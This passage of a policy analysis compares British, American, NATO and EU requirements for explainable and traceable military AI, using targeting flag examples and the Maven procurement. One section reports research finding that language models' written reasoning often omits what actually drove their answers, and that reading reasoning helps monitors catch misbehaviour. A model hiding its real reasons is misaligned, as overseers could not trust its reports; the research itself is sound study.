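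Before British forces use an ally's AI, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The officer has a weaker duty when Britain shares its own AI with an ally, and should check, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with that policy. An American supplier that met every requirement of the Pentagon's 2026 strategy would therefore still have to meet the British rules on understanding.

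The ministry separately reviews the legality of all new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse how they have divided tasks between people and AI, partly to produce evidence for these reviews. It does not specify how much of a system's workings the reviewing lawyer must understand.

The directive's "musts" bind ministry staff as internal policy, not as an act of Parliament, and apply to suppliers mainly through contracts. Even for staff, the cover note describes the directive as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that fall short are asked to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

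### How far practice has followed

The ministry said it was at a "formative stage" in October 2025. Senior officers cited a shortage of qualified people in every statement, and the ministry accepted that it still had to turn its policy into usable guidance for particular systems. It also concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity in its organisations, though this deserves some caution because it relies on the organisations' statements about themselves.

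Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty. These include managing evidence and how people and AI interact, according to *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, PulseAugur's summary of their report. Guidance is missing partly because the second part of JSP 936, where the ministry planned to put its framework for rating ethical risk, has not been generally available to the public. Outsiders can therefore see who approves a project rated "severe" but not how a team arrives at that rating.

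*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) called Britain's 2024 guidance a promising start but said it does not specify how its principles apply to modern, adaptive AI weapons. If that guidance is JSP 936, the criticism is only partly right, because JSP 936 requires teams to test both old and new behaviour whenever they update a model, and to have procedures to keep assuring any AI that they intend to modify. But these rules are the same for a weapon as for a logistics program, and they do not specify how often a weapon that learns in the field must be reassessed.

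The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces, according to its response to a freedom of information request (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This does not necessarily break the rules, because low-risk office tools are out of scope and staff may still label their own documents. But if a model turned out to have a systematic flaw, the ministry would have no central list of the policies it had been used on.

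### A policy under revision

In December 2025 officials told the ethics panel that they wanted to refresh the 2022 approach, citing the arrival of ChatGPT among other reasons. Panel members suggested stressing how well the British principles work alongside NATO's. They also wanted people to have ways to disagree with the machine. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the panel that a false output from a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore it. This is a more practical test than explainability in general. A good second source would meet it, but an explanation would do so only if it helped the user spot mistakes.

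The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff from John Healey, then Defence Secretary, and the ministry's other leaders, has a different emphasis. They promised a new strategic approach, urged staff to be bold and undertook to "develop" the legal and ethical framework, but mentioned neither explainability nor traceability. They also wanted frontier models at all levels of classification as soon as possible, and planned to explore with the AI Security Institute, a government body, ways to evaluate any model from any supplier rapidly. Such evaluation would strengthen the evidence on performance but would not reveal where a supplier's training data came from.

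The ministry is also speeding up procurement. Since April 2026 it has put software and AI through a three-month fast-track process, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. Three months leaves little time to obtain and check a supplier's data records, especially with too few qualified staff.

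A new government under Andy Burnham has continued at the same pace. In August 2026 it agreed a partnership with Ukraine that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). This data could be much more realistic than data from British training ranges. But JSP 936 requires its provenance to be documented, which may be hard for footage that soldiers collected under fire. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the government carries out its plans.

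### The EU's AI Act and the other allies

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not settle what explainability means for military AI, because it excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act requires high-risk civilian systems to log events automatically and to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but EU law requires neither for a targeting system that serves only the military.

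The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. A company that sells the same model to a port authority and a navy has to follow the Act for the civilian product. If that product counts as high-risk, the company will already hold much of the documentation the navy might want, but the navy still has to negotiate for it.

*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) argues that governments should borrow from the Act anyway. Military AI relies on the same techniques as civilian AI and faces similar obstacles, so rules based on an application's risks could help turn broad principles into practice. Romansky acknowledges that secrecy makes armed forces reluctant to share information. This is a stronger objection to public disclosure than to internal records, since a ministry can keep detailed logs and classify them.

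Britain, which is outside the EU, already borrows from civilian practice in this way. Under JSP 936, programmes should adopt civil standards where possible, check that they fit, and consult military standards for the extra demands of military use (the "military delta"). Ministry organisations can also use a civilian department's supplier questionnaires, along with model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's purpose, performance and limits.

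International declarations are a poor guide to what other allies require. Romansky counted at least eight initiatives on military AI or autonomous weapons by 2024, and a core group of mostly European states takes part in almost all of them. The Netherlands, for instance, helped to lead the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Explainability and traceability are among the common themes of these initiatives, but Romansky still sees a "chasm" between the principles and their use in practice. The declarations are too general to show whom a ministry expects to understand a system or who has to approve it. For France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada, those details can be found only in national rules.

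The British answers are as follows:

| Question | 2022 policy | JSP 936 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must understand? | "Relevant individuals"; also suppliers, allied forces and civilians | Each group that interacts with the system or its development |
| What must they understand? | The system and its outputs, as far as the role requires | What the team's analysis shows they need; explanations of individual outputs are only recommended |
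| When? | Throughout the system's life, with the means built in at design | From the start of a project until disposal; no explicit duty to log every output for investigators |
| Does it bind? | As ministry policy, with no detailed procedure | "Musts" bind staff, but teams can tailor them if they manage the risk |

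## Where the readings conflict and what the evidence shows

### Can testing stand in for explanation?

British and American policy both lean on testing where engineers cannot explain a system's outputs. An invented example shows how far that gets a commander. Suppose a program scans drone images of 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are rocket launchers. In tests it detected 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flagged 5 percent of other vehicles. If it does equally well in the field, the results are:

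| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The program classifies 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, but only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28 percent, are right. Other vehicles outnumber launchers by 49 to one, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than there are launchers.

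In general, if the program detects a share *d* of launchers, wrongly flags a share *f* of other vehicles, and launchers make up a share *b* of all vehicles, the share of correct flags is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Tests can measure *d* and *f*, but *b* depends on where the drone is flying. With 200 launchers among the 1,000 vehicles, 83 percent of flags would be right. On a test set where half the vehicles are launchers, 95 percent would be right. A supplier could truthfully report the 95 percent figure, but it would badly mislead a commander who applied it to a battlefield where launchers are rare.

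The tests are still useful because a flag raises the chance that a vehicle is a launcher from 2 percent to 28 percent, which justifies a closer look but not a strike. Testers can also calculate separate error rates for night images, for farmland or for each range of the program's confidence score. These rates are more specific to a particular flag, and testers can calculate them without knowing how the network works. The Dutch Ministry of Defence told parliament that it will take technical measures to validate the output of AI models before operational use, for instance by running them in a simulation first.

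Testers can cover only the conditions they thought of. If the enemy starts parking decoys by the road, last month's error rates no longer apply. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, add that the parts of a complex system can interact in unexpected ways that are hard to explain, which in battle management software could lead to inaccurate targeting. They argue from the nature of such systems and don't report a measured failure. Still, a headquarters that links several models cannot assume that models that perform well separately will perform well together.

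An explanation could help the commander judge a single flag. Suppose the program marks the part of the image that most influenced it, and the mark falls on what look like launch tubes in 16 of the 19 correct flags but in only 7 of the 49 false ones, which are lorries carrying pipes. Of those 23 flags, 70 percent are correct, compared with 7 percent of the other 45, so the commander has good reason to treat the two groups differently. If the mark fell on tube-like shapes equally often in correct and false flags, a marked flag would still have only a 28 percent chance of being correct, however convincing the picture looked. An explanation is therefore useful here only if it helps separate correct flags from false ones, and somebody has to test whether it does.

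A second sensor may do better. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 18 of the launchers and two or three of the other vehicles, so 88 percent of the confirmed flags would be right. But independence is hard to get, because a second program trained on the same images would probably mistake the same pipe lorries for launchers.

Records mostly help after a strike, when it is too late to protect the people it hit. If the commander orders a strike and hits a pipe lorry, investigators with good logs can establish what the operator saw and for how long. They might also discover that seven of the 49 false flags were pipe lorries, and have analysts double-check similar flags before anyone acts on them.

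### Do explanations improve decisions?

In practice the main safeguard is a person who checks the flag. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software that NATO bought in 2025 flags objects of interest, and human analysts are still responsible for reviewing and validating its labels. In the example above, analysts would have to reject 49 of 68 flags. Research on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) gives some reason to doubt that they would.

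*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students working without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be fully accurate contradicted it. Trained crews might do better.

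Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could turn healthy suspicion into too much trust, which would be a problem for the American approach of meeting the "traceable" principle partly through training.

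Explanations do not reliably fix the problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), more than 1,600 online workers judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. An analyst shown a neatly marked image of a pipe lorry could well react the same way.

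The best evidence on the other side comes from a military simulation. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had 30 participants direct unmanned vehicles with a software agent that recommended plans. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because it had not taken into account outside information that participants had, such as the commander's intent. As the agent disclosed more of its reasoning and uncertainty, participants made better decisions, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. The sample is small, but the design suggests that the explanations worked because they let participants see what the agent had missed.

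*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a way to reconcile these results. Across five experiments, in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. A route drawn through a hard maze, for example, saves work because it is easy to trace. Much the same should hold when an AI flags a vehicle. An explanation that points to the launch tubes gives an analyst something specific to inspect, whereas a paragraph about the vehicle's general appearance gives them little to check.

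Fast operations limit the time available to check an AI system's explanations. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) cites reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many teams were presumably working in parallel, some on targets prepared long before, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a single target. But at that pace, an explanation that takes five minutes to check will often go unchecked. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

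### When a language model gives its own reasons

An officer can ask a language model why it reached a conclusion, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what drove the first answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an officer cannot assume that a detailed explanation includes the real reason for an answer.

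The problem also appears without planted hints, though less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly for each. GPT-4o mini did this systematically on 13 percent of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04 percent when allowed to reason at length.

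Stated reasoning is still useful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning caught misbehaviour better than watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They rated most leading models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Armed forces now have access to newer models, so the exact rates will have changed.

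A headquarters should probably treat a model's stated reasons as leads. If the model writes that an intercepted message places launchers near a certain bridge, an analyst can look for the message. If the message exists and supports the claim, it is evidence regardless of what happened inside the model. But a later inquiry into why the model raised the flag should not accept the model's stated reason as the cause.

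### One flag, three allies

Suppose the flag reaches a NATO headquarters where the software supplier is American, the commander is British and the legal adviser is German. The supplier points to the test results and to the officer who must approve each strike. The commander, used to British rules, asks about the software's known weaknesses and whether a separate source supports the flag. The legal adviser asks whether the commander has done everything feasible to verify that the vehicle is a military target, as the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. A 28 percent chance isn't verification, so if there were time, all three would probably agree to send another drone.

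The two readings conflict when no spare drone is available to check a suspected launcher that may fire in four minutes. The supplier can say that the system performed as tested and that a human is in charge. The lawyer can reply that a person can approve a flag without having grounds to do so. NATO's phrase "appropriately understandable" supports both readings.

No outside body decides between the allies' readings. The German government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (2026), calls human control centrally important and notes that neither the UN nor the EU has a mechanism for a final review of AI-supported targeting systems. States that have ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions review their own weapons. All EU members have ratified it, but the United States has not.

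Autonomous weapons may not allow even four minutes. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines a chain of allied systems in which one state requires a human to authorise every engagement and another lets the machine attack within an approved area. If a strike goes wrong, the responsible party might be the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors supplied the target, or the commander who set up the network, and nobody has decided in advance which. Oktenli notes that German and American policy do differ here, though the German text he relies on is the 2021 agreement of a coalition that has since left office.

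One proposal is for each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form, and for the shared system to apply the strictest one and log which it applied. This would improve traceability considerably, but it would also hold every ally to the pace of the most cautious one, which the others might not accept during a missile attack. The rule "a human must approve" is also easy to write into software, but "the human must understand the flag" is not, unless the allies replace it with something a machine can check, such as confirmation by a second sensor.

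In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lt. Col. Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Maven task force, explains how staff can already restrict the use of shared data. If a nation supplies an image that others may not use for targeting, staff can tag it to keep it out of all targeting workflows. Allies can therefore share a platform despite having different rules about who may use which data, but it is harder to accommodate different rules about how well someone must understand an output.

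### What NATO has disclosed about Maven

NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System is the natural test of the principle, because NATO bought it for its own headquarters, where the Review Board's planned standard would be binding. Member states may ignore that standard. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NCIA, the NATO agency that handles such purchases, dates the deal with the American company Palantir to 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined the requirement. The agency called this one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. The system's uses include targeting and intelligence, and its AI includes machine learning and language models. Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* reports that NATO did not disclose the contract's value.

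The announcement does not mention the Principles of Responsible Use or the Review Board, and neither does the account of the system's "full technical operational capability" in June 2026, published by the Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's training centre in Norway. There is no known public assessment of Maven against the principles. NATO may have done one privately, since its AI project leaders are supposed to assess their own projects periodically, and an assessment of a targeting system would contain secrets. But a one-page summary of who checked what would reveal little to an enemy, and NATO has publicised the security accreditation.

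More is known about how Maven was tested. Janes reported that, for technical reasons, Maven was not due for official testing alongside other systems at NATO's 2025 interoperability exercise. NATO first used it in an exercise in May 2025. That August, the task force's director, Col. Arnel David, told the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) that a larger exercise later in the year would be the first real test. Headquarters staff were due to start using the system months before that exercise. The agency later confirmed that Maven met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations. The announcements do not list those requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerned how well users understand the outputs. In March 2026, a year after the purchase, a NATO deputy commander, Vice Adm. Morley, said that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can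 do for us", Janes reported. He was talking about the system's potential, not about how its models work.

Traceability looks somewhat better. David told SIGNAL Media that NATO holds the data on its own servers and controls every software update. NATO should therefore at least know which version was running on a given day. Lubecke said that data rules stay cryptographically attached to each item as it moves between systems. Neither said whether Maven logs what an analyst saw before accepting a flag, which is the information investigators would want most.

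Maven's growth will make it harder to check. It has more than 10,000 users and can run any AI model, including ones from France's Mistral and America's Meta. According to AFCEA, David said in Brussels in 2026 that his team of eight had connected 15 other systems in under a year and that users had built almost 50 new applications. He expected hundreds of builders by the end of the year. He also described plans for a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", which would link some allies' sensors to other allies' weapons. An assessment made at purchase would cover only a small part of this.

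Several European allies have been wary of Maven, though seldom because of explainability. Gray (2026) reports in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* that Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, citing concerns about relying on an American company, and that the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private firm's employees should have access to the national military database. Palantir replied that customers can run the software without its staff and that neither it nor Washington can switch it off. France is testing its own system, Arcadia.

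The Netherlands will keep using Palantir's software while it builds a European alternative. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support System’* (2026), an internal memo, lists three safeguards for the interim: only vetted Dutch nationals may work on the system, all data stay under Dutch control, and access covers only metadata. These safeguards protect data but would not help a Dutch officer judge whether a flag is right. The European system could be just as opaque.

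### Has American policy left the consensus?

In November 2026 the Estonian institute ICDS argued that the allies' agreement on AI has broken down at its most important point. The agreement had depended on American leadership, and competition with China has since led the second Trump administration to take a different approach. Citing the president's memorandum NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's 2026 strategy, ICDS sees a cultural gap between the United States, which increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, and Europe, which concentrates on adopting AI safely, transparently and accountably. It concludes that European allies must be able to use military AI, including the most advanced models, without the United States.

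ICDS is right about American priorities but overstates the contrast with Europe. Britain has cut the time for some software purchases to three months, and its ministers want frontier models at every level of classification. NATO, which European governments help to run, bought a targeting system in six months and has not yet explained in public how the system meets the alliance's principles.

Others think the common baseline still holds, or at least that the problem lies elsewhere. Bekkers, Bumpers and Tucker summarised a 2025 workshop on military technology at which one group concluded that the challenge was putting shared objectives into practice across different countries, rather than "divergent priorities". This is only modest support, because the same group noted differences in national ambition and tolerance for risk, and the workshop predates both of the American documents ICDS relies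 on. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* likewise treats "unmanaged decoupling" as a greater concern than competing approaches, though it compares NATO with the EU.

The principles also remain in official texts. The Dutch government told parliament that it endorses them, and an EU white paper on trustworthy defence AI refers to them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*. That article also notes that the American AI plan of July 2025 calls for systems to be "secure and reliable" without defining either word. The United States has not renounced NATO's principles, and the latest public version of Directive 3000.09 still contains the "explainable" clause.

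Both sides can be right because the baseline requires so little. Europeans can no longer reasonably expect American weapons and software to come with the explanations and records they want. That matters more to the German lawyer with four minutes to assess a flag than whether Washington still subscribes to the text.
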